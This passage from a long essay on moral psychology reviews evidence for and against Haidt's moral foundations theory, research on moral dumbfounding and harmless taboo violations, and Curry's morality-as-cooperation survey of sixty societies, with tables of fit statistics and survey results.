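The third study resembled the forum author's question about selling a grandparent's body. The researchers asked 8,193 visitors to a website how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or accept a blood transfusion from a child molester, if nobody would ever know. Answers ranged from doing it for free to refusing any sum. Conservatives wanted much more money than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or purity. After the researchers controlled for churchgoing and other traits, conservatives were also very slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness. Graham and colleagues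 suspect that conservatives dislike trading any moral rule for anything else. If so, people differ in how firmly they hold their values as well as in which values they hold. Libertarians were the most willing to violate all five foundations for money.

For the last study, the researchers counted moral words in 69 sermons from liberal Unitarian churches and 34 from conservative Southern Baptist ones. Words about harm made up 0.44 per cent of the Unitarian sermons and 0.26 per cent of the Baptist ones, while words about purity made up 0.25 per cent of the Unitarian sermons and 0.64 per cent of the Baptist ones. The counts of words about groups contradicted the prediction until readers checked the context and found that Unitarians often used them to praise independence. The sermon result is the weakest of the four. In a much larger replication, only about 30 per cent of the tests succeeded,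 and the effects were roughly 38 times smaller.

The survey differences are more robust, but their meaning is uncertain. Haidt's account suggests that people's moral sensitivities draw them towards one political side. Zakharin and Bates describe research in which foundation scores changed over time and seemed to follow from political attitudes instead. In an experiment, people also answered differently when the items contained cues about which party or group supported them. In samples of Black respondents, foundation scores had almost no correlation with political orientation.

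The size of the gap may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people in Britain and the United States to compare moral violations, and found that liberals and conservatives relied on much the same foundations. They argue that different ratings of abstract principles do not imply different intuitions. For example, a liberal may say that loyalty is not very relevant to morality and still find a particular betrayal as bad as a conservative does.

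### Two dimensions, five or seven

Other researchers have tested the five-factor model many times. These are some of the results that Zakharin and Bates collected.

| Sample | People | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 26,014 | 0.824 | 0.048 |
| 27 countries, 20-item version with regrouped items | 8,055 | 0.853 | 0.084 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.829 | 0.063 |
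| Türkiye, three samples | 1,432 | 0.850 | 0.104 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | 0.749 | 0.078 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | 0.681 | 0.068 |

None of these reaches the standard for CFI. Some critics concluded that the answers contain only two dimensions. A British team, for example, thought "compassion" and "traditionalism" could account for them. But Zakharin and Bates, who tested 2,039 people in Britain, found that two factors fit no better than five, with a CFI of 0.699 against 0.724. The two camps may not disagree about much. Exam results can show both one broad ability in mathematics and separate abilities in algebra and geometry, and both descriptions can be right.

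Part of the trouble comes from the form of the questions. Some people rate nearly every consideration as extremely relevant but are reluctant to agree with statements, so their answers to all fifteen relevance items rise together for reasons unrelated to any foundation. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better once it allowed for the two kinds of item. The form of the questions may also explain the most favourable cross-cultural result. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, tested the model in 30 societies, both "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD, using only relevance items, and got a CFI of 0.94 in both groups.

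In the British sample, allowing for question format raised the CFI of the five-factor model only to 0.839. Zakharin and Bates therefore kept adding to the model until it fitted. They split loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community, and separated disgust at unnatural things from a "sanctity" factor to do with God, chastity and the roles of men and women. Care and fairness stayed as they were, and the model now had seven foundations. They also added the individualizing and binding groups, a general left-right dimension, and a tendency to score high or low on everything. The final model reached a CFI of 0.964.

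This model has 232 adjustable parameters, compared with 100 in the plain five-factor model, so it might fit better only because it is more flexible. However, it was built on half of the sample and also fitted the other half. It then fitted better than its rivals in four further samples, although its CFI among Chinese students, 0.932, fell short of the standard. The distinctions are probably real features of how people answer these thirty questions. Whether they are separate foundations is less clear, since three items that religious people tend to endorse would form a factor wherever some people are more religious than others.

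### Comparing countries

Researchers can compare two countries' average scores only if the questions work the same way in both. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, but the best translation of "chastity" in one of them is a word that people use only for nuns. Fewer people there will call chastity important, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they care less about purity. Statisticians check whether the questions work the same way at three levels. The items should fall into the same groups in each country, they should have the same loadings, and people with equal concern for a foundation should give the same average answer to each item. The third level requires each item to have the same intercept in both countries, which is the average answer expected at a baseline level of concern.

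The original questionnaire has often failed these checks. The team that surveyed 27 countries found that its scores did not support comparisons between countries, and another team found that the intercepts differed between Black and White Americans. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues report that a comparison of Iran with the United States failed at all three levels. Translators had struggled with the idea that an act might be wrong because it is "unnatural". Among Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations another, while in Iran all five foundations were closely linked.

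### The revised questionnaire

Atari, Haidt and Graham were among those who then wrote a replacement, the MFQ-2. The old fairness scale had mixed two ideas. One cook may think that the staff should split the tips evenly, and another that whoever worked hardest should get the most, yet both are appealing to fairness. Atari and colleagues replaced the fairness foundation with equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers reward according to merit or contribution. They wrote 116 statements, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and kept 36, six for each foundation. They also dropped the relevance ratings. People now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

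The main test covered 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each. When the researchers pooled everyone and let each item load on any factor, a six-factor model fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.979. When they tested the same structure across the separate nations, the CFI fell to 0.896. They consider this a good fit, and it is respectable for such varied samples, but it falls below the standard that critics had applied to the old questionnaire.

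Equality and proportionality look like separate concerns. Their average correlation across nations was slightly positive, at 0.21, whereas it would be negative if they were opposite ends of one scale. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People on the left cared more about equality, and people on the right cared more about proportionality.

Comparisons between nations improved too. The researchers accept a foundation for these comparisons if no more than a quarter of its intercepts differ between nations.

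| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Intercepts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 5.3% |
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 24.6% |
| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 16.7% |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 39.5% |

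Purity fails as a foundation, and its items are an odd collection. The statement that one should treat the body like a temple was more strongly connected to authority than to purity. Purity also showed the widest gap between religious groups, with Muslims averaging 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45.

The other five foundations pass, but the table suggests another problem. Japan comes last on five of the six foundations and Egypt first on five. Egyptians may care more than the Japanese about equal shares, rewards for merit, obedience and the suffering of strangers, or they may use the top of the scale more freely while the Japanese stay near the middle. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by comparing intercepts item by item, because a habit that raises every answer equally looks just like a higher average.

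Comparing foundations within a nation avoids this problem, but some foundations have items that are easier to agree with than others. In all 19 nations, either equality or purity had the lowest average. The equality items include the claim that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, while the care items include the claim that people should comfort those going through something hard. The second claim is much easier to agree with, so the averages don't show that people value care more than equality.

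The division between individualizing and binding foundations did not appear in most of the nations Atari and colleagues studied. They looked for clusters among the six foundations and found only one in 16 of the 19 nations. Authority had the strongest links with the other foundations in 14 nations. Care and equality formed a separate cluster in Ireland and New Zealand, as they had in an American sample, while equality and purity did so in Peru. Haidt's best-known contrast may therefore describe some English-speaking countries better than humanity as a whole. Even this evidence covers only part of each country's population, because the respondents all had enough education to complete an online survey, as Atari and colleagues acknowledged in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

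### Conflicts within one person

Factor analysis works on differences between people. If everyone detested cruelty equally, their answers about it would not vary and no care factor would appear, however important care was to them. Separate factors show that a researcher can predict little about someone's views on one matter from their views on another. This is good evidence against the idea that people differ only in how moral they are.

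High scores on both loyalty and fairness are not evidence that a person's values are incoherent. A woman who scores 28 out of 30 on each might discover that her oldest friend at work has been claiming credit for a junior colleague's ideas. She may be badly torn, or she may have decided long ago that loyalty to a friend doesn't extend to cheating, and report him that afternoon. Her scores would be the same in either case, because she rated each consideration separately and never had to choose between them.

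The survey about money comes closer to measuring priorities, since someone who would betray a friend for $1,000 but wants $100,000 to cheat a stranger has ranked the two acts. Someone who answers "never" to both hasn't ranked them, and might have a rule for cases where every option breaks one of the two prohibitions or might have no idea what to do.

The factors also don't show that the foundations are innate. A questionnaire about music would probably produce separate factors for opera and heavy metal, but nobody thinks that evolution prepared people for either. Critics have tried to test innateness more directly through heritability, and Zakharin and Bates cite a study that found no evidence that foundation scores are heritable. Haidt replied on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that the researchers had measured each foundation with only two items, too few to give reliable scores,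 and that he would not endorse any version of the questionnaire with fewer than 20 items in all. His objection is fair, because random error in the scores makes genetic influence harder to detect.

Heritability would not settle whether the foundations are innate anyway, since a trait that everyone inherits in the same form has no heritability. Genes give nearly all people two legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents. A universal first draft could likewise be innate without being heritable in this sense, although Graham and colleagues also expect some inherited variation. A more direct test would compare how readily young children learn different moral rules, since Haidt claims that the foundations make some rules easier to learn than others.

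## Harmless acts that people condemn

Someone who says on a questionnaire that chastity matters may value it for its own sake, or may be thinking of betrayed spouses and unwanted children. Psychologists have tried to separate these motives by asking people whether acts with no apparent victim are wrong.

### The family that ate its dog

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) addressed a dispute between two groups of psychologists. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues held that moral issues everywhere concern harm, rights or justice. Shweder had found that some Indians also moralized food and dress, but Turiel's group replied that those Indians saw harm where Americans saw none. For example, people in the town Shweder studied believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would end up offending her dead husband's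 spirit. To test this reply, Haidt and colleagues needed acts that would offend people who agreed that nobody was hurt.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias wrote five stories. In one, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it for dinner. In another, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In the third, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. In the fourth, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In the last, which only adults heard, a man has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it.

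Interviewers told these stories to 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and poor Recife. In each city, half the people came from well-off groups (the adults in these groups were university students) and half from poorer ones. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be acceptable as a custom in another country. People who wanted someone to interfere and rejected the custom abroad were treating the act as morally wrong, not just bad manners. The table gives the percentage of adults' answers that expressed each view.

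| Adults | Stop or punish, all stories | Stop or punish, dog | Wrong abroad too, all stories | Wrong abroad too, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63 | 57 | 70 | 60 |
| Recife, students | 35 | 40 | 26 | 13 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 57 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 80 | 63 | 57 |
| Philadelphia, students | 19 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

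Social class affected people's answers more than country did. Students in Philadelphia answered more like Brazilian students than like poorer people in their own city. Although the Philadelphia students said the acts would bother them in 65 per cent of cases, more often than any Brazilian group did, they seldom thought this a reason to condemn anyone.

In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, people's verdicts on foreign customs matched their answers about being bothered 70 per cent of the time and their answers about harm only 56 per cent of the time. In the permissive groups, the verdicts matched answers about harm more often, 66 per cent of the time compared with 55 per cent for answers about being bothered.

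Class is a loose label here because the poorer Philadelphians were all Black and mostly Baptist, while the richer ones were all White and included many Jews and Catholics. The data can't show whether income, religion, schooling or something else made the difference. People also said little about purity. Disgust, sin, human dignity and the natural order came up in at most 16 per cent of any adult group's explanations, and every group appealed more often to duty and respect.

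### Condemning without a reason

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told about thirty students at the University of Virginia the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer then pressed the students for their reasons and challenged their objections. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for instance, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception.

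At first 20 per cent of the students said the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 per cent did. The rest still condemned the act, and many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people keep a moral judgement without being able to give reasons for it. Haidt told The Believer that some students seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and saw no need for a reason. He took the interviews as support for his view that intuition comes before reasoning.

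Harmless acts that people condemn are the hardest cases for anyone who thinks morality is about one thing. A theorist who reduces morality to harm has to find a victim in the story of Julie and Mark, and one who reduces it to cooperation has to find somebody they cheated or let down. Loyalty and obedience are easier for a cooperative theory to explain, because a deserter lets down the rest of the army. Two of the five earlier stories are also fairly easy, since breaking a promise is a standard way of cheating and a flag is the emblem of a group. The theory has more trouble with the other three, about the dog, the siblings and the chicken.

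### Doubts about the happy ending

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people thought the siblings' act was harmful and had merely stopped saying so. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would survive undamaged (25) or that nobody would suffer (20).

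The researchers then ran a version of the interviews with 28 other students. Twenty-one condemned the act, none of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual measure, those 15 were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 still expected the act to have bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to answer as if no harm had occurred. Many had also dropped the objection that the act could have caused harm, although that objection can hold even when no harm results, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely.

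In a third study, 53 students judged the siblings' act and, four weeks later, answered questions about their beliefs and principles. Only 14 accepted both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the act. When interviewed, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth stuck to his judgement without a reason. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

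This is good evidence that most people have reasons for condemning such acts, but the reasons need not be about harm. Forty-two per cent of the students thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody is harmed. A pluralist could cite that answer as support, though about 71 per cent of the students who gave it defended it by citing bad consequences for people in general. The estimate also leaves out everyone who doubted the story's happy ending, and some of them may have doubted it because they already thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to think the doubts were insincere.

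### Dumbfounding outside the West

For almost two decades the Virginia interviews were the only evidence for dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues then reproduced it at lower rates in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). In two of their studies, 20 and 16 per cent of participants admitted that they had no reason for their judgement.

In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for moral dumbfounding in China, in India, and in a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. After reading counterarguments, participants chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a reason. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the people who answered.

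| Group and story | Nothing wrong | Wrong, no reason | Wrong, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, eating flesh from a discarded corpse | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| India, sex between siblings | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| India, pushing a man off a bridge | 23 | 26 | 51 |
| Middle East and others, eating the dog | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| Middle East and others, pushing a man off a bridge | 17 | 23 | 60 |

Dumbfounding is evidently not limited to American students. McHugh and colleagues also report that some people still gave dumbfounded answers in an earlier experiment of theirs, which was more accurate than Royzman's method at excluding people with a harm-based or norm-based reason.

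The bridge story makes it harder to draw conclusions about purity. In it, someone pushes a man to his death to stop a runaway trolley that is heading towards five people. The dead man is plainly a victim, yet people ran out of reasons at least as often as they did over the dog. Running out of reasons is therefore poor evidence that a judgement has nothing to do with harm. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through practice, much as they learn other categories. People avoid discussing taboos, so they get plenty of practice at condemning the act and hardly any at explaining why.

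### A victim in every wrong

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues go further than Royzman and claim that perceived harm underlies all moral judgement. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm as involving two minds, an agent who intentionally causes damage and a victim who suffers it. The more closely an act seems to fit this template, the more strongly people condemn it, which is why child abuse seems so much worse than double-parking. On this view, the widow's fish is an ordinary case of perceived harm, because the people who condemn her for eating it believe that a ghost suffers.

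People name victims when researchers ask for them. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 40 per cent of participants said that defiling a dead animal could harm the animal, 35 per cent said it could harm the person doing it and 5 per cent said it could harm society. Different ideas about victims may also explain political disagreements. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) reports twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives disagreed about who or what is especially vulnerable to harm, including the environment and the divine. Assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than Haidt's foundations did.

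Haidt and colleagues had already offered a different explanation for such answers in 1993, that people who condemn an act may invent a harm to justify themselves. One child seemed to do this when he said, hesitantly, that the pieces of flag might block the drain. Haidt and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only cases in which a person said that the act would bother them but that nobody was hurt. Poorer adults still rejected the custom abroad in 60 to 79 per cent of these cases, depending on the city. If perceived harm were necessary for condemnation, that figure should have been close to zero.

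Pratt and colleagues argue that critics define harm too narrowly, as physical violence or emotional damage. Someone who says that nobody was hurt might still feel that the family wronged the dog. But the idea of harm explains less as it becomes broader. If a man says that eating the dog degraded the family, Gray can call the degradation a harm and a defender of purity can call it a defilement, yet both would make the same predictions about him.

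Experiments can separate the effects of harm and disgust by varying them independently. Pratt and colleagues asked 196 Americans about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. The illness was either highly contagious or harmless to others, and Jordan either looked healthy or had oozing boils. Contagion accounted for about a third of the variation in how far people treated the visit as a moral issue, while the boils made no detectable difference. Disgust from an unrelated source also seems to have little effect on moral judgement. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an analysis of more than 50 studies, which found that inducing disgust had only a small effect, and none after correction for publication bias.

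These results are evidence against the idea that any feeling of disgust leads people to condemn. They are weaker evidence against a purity value, because Jordan did not choose to have boils, whereas the family chose to eat the dog.

Even if Gray is right, people may not have simple values. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) argues that perceptions of harm depend on culture, so one kind of moral mind can produce many values. A list of everyone and everything covered by the short harm template might be very long. A morality based on harm also doesn't have to be based on cooperation, since a hermit who cooperates with no one can still pity a trapped fox.

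### Purity and self-control

Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard defend the cooperative theory in *Moral disciplining* (2023), where they try to explain why so many societies condemn lust, gluttony, alcohol and even music and dancing. They argue that cooperation requires self-control, because a person has to resist immediate temptations for later benefits. In their view, people condemn indulgence because they think it weakens self-control, and praise sobriety, modesty and piety because they think these strengthen it.

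The repeated swaps between Ann and Bob show why a partner's self-control matters. With a 0.9 chance of another round, a patient player expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from cheating. Suppose Bob is impatient and also values each round half as much as the one before. Each round then counts 0.45 times as much as the previous one, so cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.5, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.45/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.8, so Bob will cheat. If Ann believes that heavy drinking makes people impatient, she has a reason to care whether Bob drinks heavily, even though his drinking does her no direct harm.

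Fitouchi and his co-authors support the theory with psychological, historical and ethnographic evidence, and use it to explain why puritanism has declined in the West. It has the advantage of covering pleasures that disgust nobody, such as dancing. A result from 1993 also fits the theory. Philadelphia's school authorities refused to let interviewers read the story of the kissing siblings in public schools, so the poorer children there heard about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can keep eating sweets. Eighty per cent of them wanted someone to stop or punish him, compared with 67 per cent for the family that ate its dog. The boy has no self-control and hurts nobody else. But vomiting is also disgusting and bad for him, so the result fits all the rival theories too.

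The theory has more trouble explaining why people condemn the family that ate its dog. The family did not give in to a craving and cooked the dog for only one dinner, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust them less with money afterwards. The theory fits temperance and chastity much better than it fits taboos about which bodies people may eat. In their reply to commentators, *The puritanical moral contract*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023) acknowledge that the theory's notion of purity was also questioned, as was the role of popular beliefs about self-control in moral judgement.

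### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could try to change people's beliefs about harm and see whether their moral judgments change too. Smoking is a precedent, since according to Pratt and colleagues, people long regarded it as a personal choice and began to condemn it morally only when they learned that second-hand smoke harms children. If disapproval of eating a dead pet is really a concern about harm, it should fade as people become convinced that the meat is safe and that no person, animal or spirit minds. If purity is a separate value, most of the disapproval should remain.

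To test the self-control account, researchers would have to separate disgusting acts from indulgent ones. They might describe a man who eats a small portion of his dead dog once a year, on a fixed date, without appetite and after a week's fast. He shows more discipline than most people, so a concern with self-control gives little reason to condemn him, but a concern with purity gives as much reason as before. They could then ask whether participants would lend him money. If someone would trust the man with their savings and sees no victim, but still thinks his custom is wrong in every country, they hold a value that neither harm nor trust explains.

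Even that person's disapproval might have evolved because it once helped people choose reliable partners. Comparing societies would be a better test of this historical claim. If purity rules arose to protect trust, they should be strictest where people depend most on their neighbours' self-control, and looser where courts and insurance reduce that dependence. Rules that arose to prevent disease should instead be strictest where infection is most common, however good the courts are.

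## Cooperative behaviour judged good in sixty societies

Fitouchi and his co-authors tried to fit purity into a cooperative theory of morality. Oliver Scott Curry, an Oxford researcher, gives purity no place of its own in his theory, morality-as-cooperation. He argues that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. He defines cooperation as any interaction in which everyone can gain, which game theorists call a non-zero-sum game. Poker, by contrast, is zero-sum, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

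Game theorists and biologists have found several problems of cooperation, so Curry expects several kinds of moral value. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) lists seven.

| Type of cooperation | Problem | Solution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Genes spread if they make animals help relatives who carry copies | Care for relatives, avoid inbreeding | Family |
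| Mutualism | People gain by acting together but don't know what others will do | Form alliances, follow local conventions | Group loyalty |
| Exchange | Someone can take a benefit and give nothing back | Return favours, punish or forgive cheats | Reciprocity |
| Contest, hawkish side | Fighting over something hurts both sides | Display strength and courage | Heroism |
| Contest, dovish side | The same | Give way to the stronger party | Deference |
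| Division | The same, when the thing can be split | Share it out | Fairness |
| Possession | The same, when someone already holds it | Leave it with the holder | Property |

Mutualism is the game of the two drivers who have to keep to the same side, and exchange is the repeated swap between Ann and Bob. Kinship is cooperation only in a rather stretched sense, because the genes benefit but the helper doesn't. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring to let a sibling raise three more can spread, since those three are genetically equivalent to one and a half of the animal's own.

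The last four types deal with conflict. Suppose two evenly matched herders want a pasture worth 4, and the loser of a fight suffers injuries worth 10. If they fight, each can expect half of 4 minus half of 10, or −3. If one looks fierce and the other backs down, they get 4 and 0. If the newcomer leaves the pasture to whoever was there first, they also get 4 and 0, and if they split it, they get 2 each. Any of these is better than fighting, so Curry counts both boldness and humility as cooperative, although they look like opposites.

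The theory implies that people everywhere will approve of all seven kinds of behaviour. Curry allows one exception. People may condemn a cooperative act when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when bank robbers are loyal to one another.

### Searching the ethnographic record

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for societies that break this rule. They used a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies indexed by subject at the paragraph level. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The sample is spread out because neighbouring societies copy one another, so two neighbours with the same rule may be only one piece of evidence.

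The researchers collected every paragraph indexed under ethics or norms and searched the archive for others, using headings such as "Mutual Aid" and combinations of keywords. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Even a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as good. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two found relevant. The table gives their initial agreement as kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

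| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Societies (of 60) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 0.75 |

All but one of the 962 moral judgements in the final data were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed they feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property. Curry and his co-authors think a display of dominance outweighed property here. They may be right, but this explanation also shows that the prediction is hard to refute, since someone who breaks one of the seven rules will often be following another.

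The result is still strong evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit. The coders often disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, but never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval. No society in the sample treated helping relatives or returning favours as generally wrong.

Curry claimed more than the study establishes when he said, in an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." On average, a society's records showed approval of 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and only nine societies clearly approved of dividing disputed resources. Some of the gaps probably come from the records and the coding. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values, and the coders counted fairness only where sharing something out settled or prevented a dispute, although ethnographers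 reported plenty of praise for sharing in general. The missing values may well exist, but the study didn't find them in these records.

The study's coding rules also counted behaviour as cooperative even if it benefited only one's own group. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", and helping one's group included favouring its members and going to war for it. Raiders would therefore score well for dividing their plunder fairly and not robbing each other, even though they robbed outsiders.

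Alfano, Cheong and Curry's *Moral universals* (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, 196 of them new according to the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, Curry's group at Oxford. The researchers used a computer to count words from a dictionary they had compiled for the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The counts agreed with the earlier hand-coding well enough to validate the method. Counting words is cruder than reading, though, because "brave" can appear in a passage that mocks the brave. Both studies also used the same archive, so anything that ethnographers tended to overlook is missing from both.

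### A theory behind the list

In *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Curry objects that Haidt's list of five foundations does not come from any theory of cooperation, so Haidt cannot tell what it is missing. He thinks it lacks separate foundations for family, reciprocity, bravery and property, the forms of cooperation that biologists understand best. Haidt also treats both returning a favour and dividing a cake as fairness, though they solve different problems. Curry would drop care because it combines kindness to relatives, friends and strangers, which have different causes. He would also drop purity because avoiding germs, like avoiding predators, is not a problem of cooperation.

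The criticism about omissions is fair, and the revised version of Haidt's questionnaire still has no scales for family, bravery or property. But Curry's count of seven is less principled than he suggests. He too got his list by reviewing a literature, and he describes it as "at least" seven. Game theory doesn't settle whether the two sides of a contest are one value or two, or whether gratitude and forgiveness should count separately from reciprocity. It does provide a reason for each item on the list and a place to look for more.

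Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa wrote a questionnaire to test whether people's answers fall into seven groups, one for each value. Like Haidt's original, it has one half for relevance ratings and one for moral statements, with three items per value in each half. In the first of four studies, 1,392 British adults rated all seven values as relevant, from 54 out of 100 for deference to 67 for family. Factor analysis found the seven predicted groups in both halves. In the second study, 1,042 other British adults answered Haidt's questionnaire, and their answers did not fall into his five foundations. In the third, 469 Americans answered both questionnaires. Curry's seven groups appeared again in the relevance ratings, but the moral statements produced only five, with loyalty merging into reciprocity and heroism into deference. The fourth study retested 137 of these Americans a month later, and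 their answers to Curry's questionnaire were somewhat more stable than their answers to Haidt's.

The researchers also measured how well each theory's model fitted the answers. They accepted a CFI above 0.90, which is more lenient than the usual 0.95. The table shows which models passed.

| Model | Curry, UK | Curry, US | Haidt, UK | Haidt, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ratings only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
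| Moral statements only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both halves, simply combined | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both halves, with separate factors for each | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Both halves, with an allowance for question format | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Curry and colleagues conclude that the results support their seven factors and not Haidt's five. Their questionnaire did better, but by less than that conclusion implies, and neither theory's moral statements fitted its model. The choice of items also helped their questionnaire. Curry's team began with 154 items and kept 42, partly by choosing those that correlated best with others on the same value. The three relevance items for heroism are whether someone acted heroically, showed courage or was brave. People who rate one as relevant will nearly always rate the others as relevant too, so a separate factor for heroism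 is not very surprising. For fairness and property, people's relevance ratings did not correlate with their agreement with the moral statements, which makes it doubtful that the two halves of the questionnaire measure the same thing.

*Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports an independent test on 445 people that found the same split. The relevance ratings met the usual standards of fit, but the moral statements and the full questionnaire did not. Two further experiments, with 576 people in Turkey and 921 in the United States, manipulated the scarcity of resources and found no effect on how strongly people endorsed the seven values. Curry expects people's values to depend on which kinds of cooperation their circumstances reward, but a brief experiment may be too weak to change values learned over years.

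### Elements and molecules

The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab argues that seven values can account for the wide range of things people praise because the values are "elements" that combine into more complex "molecules". Family and deference make filial piety, the special respect that children owe their parents. Family and reciprocity make blood revenge. Fairness and property make queuing, which shares something out on a first-come, first-served basis. Seven elements form 21 pairs, and Curry and his co-authors found a recognized virtue or custom to match each pair. If each element can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>7</sup> − 1, or 127, possible combinations, and many more if vices can be included, as in honour among thieves.

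This idea is attractive because it reconciles a short list with a great variety of customs, but finding a match for every pair is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the matches themselves, and the theory doesn't specify what a combination should look like. They derive common ownership from group loyalty and respect for property, and a begging monk's vow of poverty from humility and respect for property. In both cases, combining respect for property with another element produces a rule against owning things privately. If a combination can include an element and yet produce nearly its opposite, an observer could find that element almost anywhere.

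The idea also does little to shorten a description of human values, because someone who knew the seven elements would still have to find out which combinations a particular society has adopted, what each one requires and which take priority.

### Approval of things other than cooperation

The survey of 60 societies could have found a society that condemned one of the seven cooperative behaviours, but the coders weren't looking for an eighth value. Its finding that people everywhere praise cooperation therefore doesn't show that cooperation is all they praise. Of the 3,460 paragraphs, 2,699 contained nothing about the moral standing of the seven behaviours. Many of these may have been irrelevant, but Curry and colleagues mention coming across other moral matters in their reading, including laziness, truthfulness, chastity, hospitality and the conduct of spirits and ancestors.

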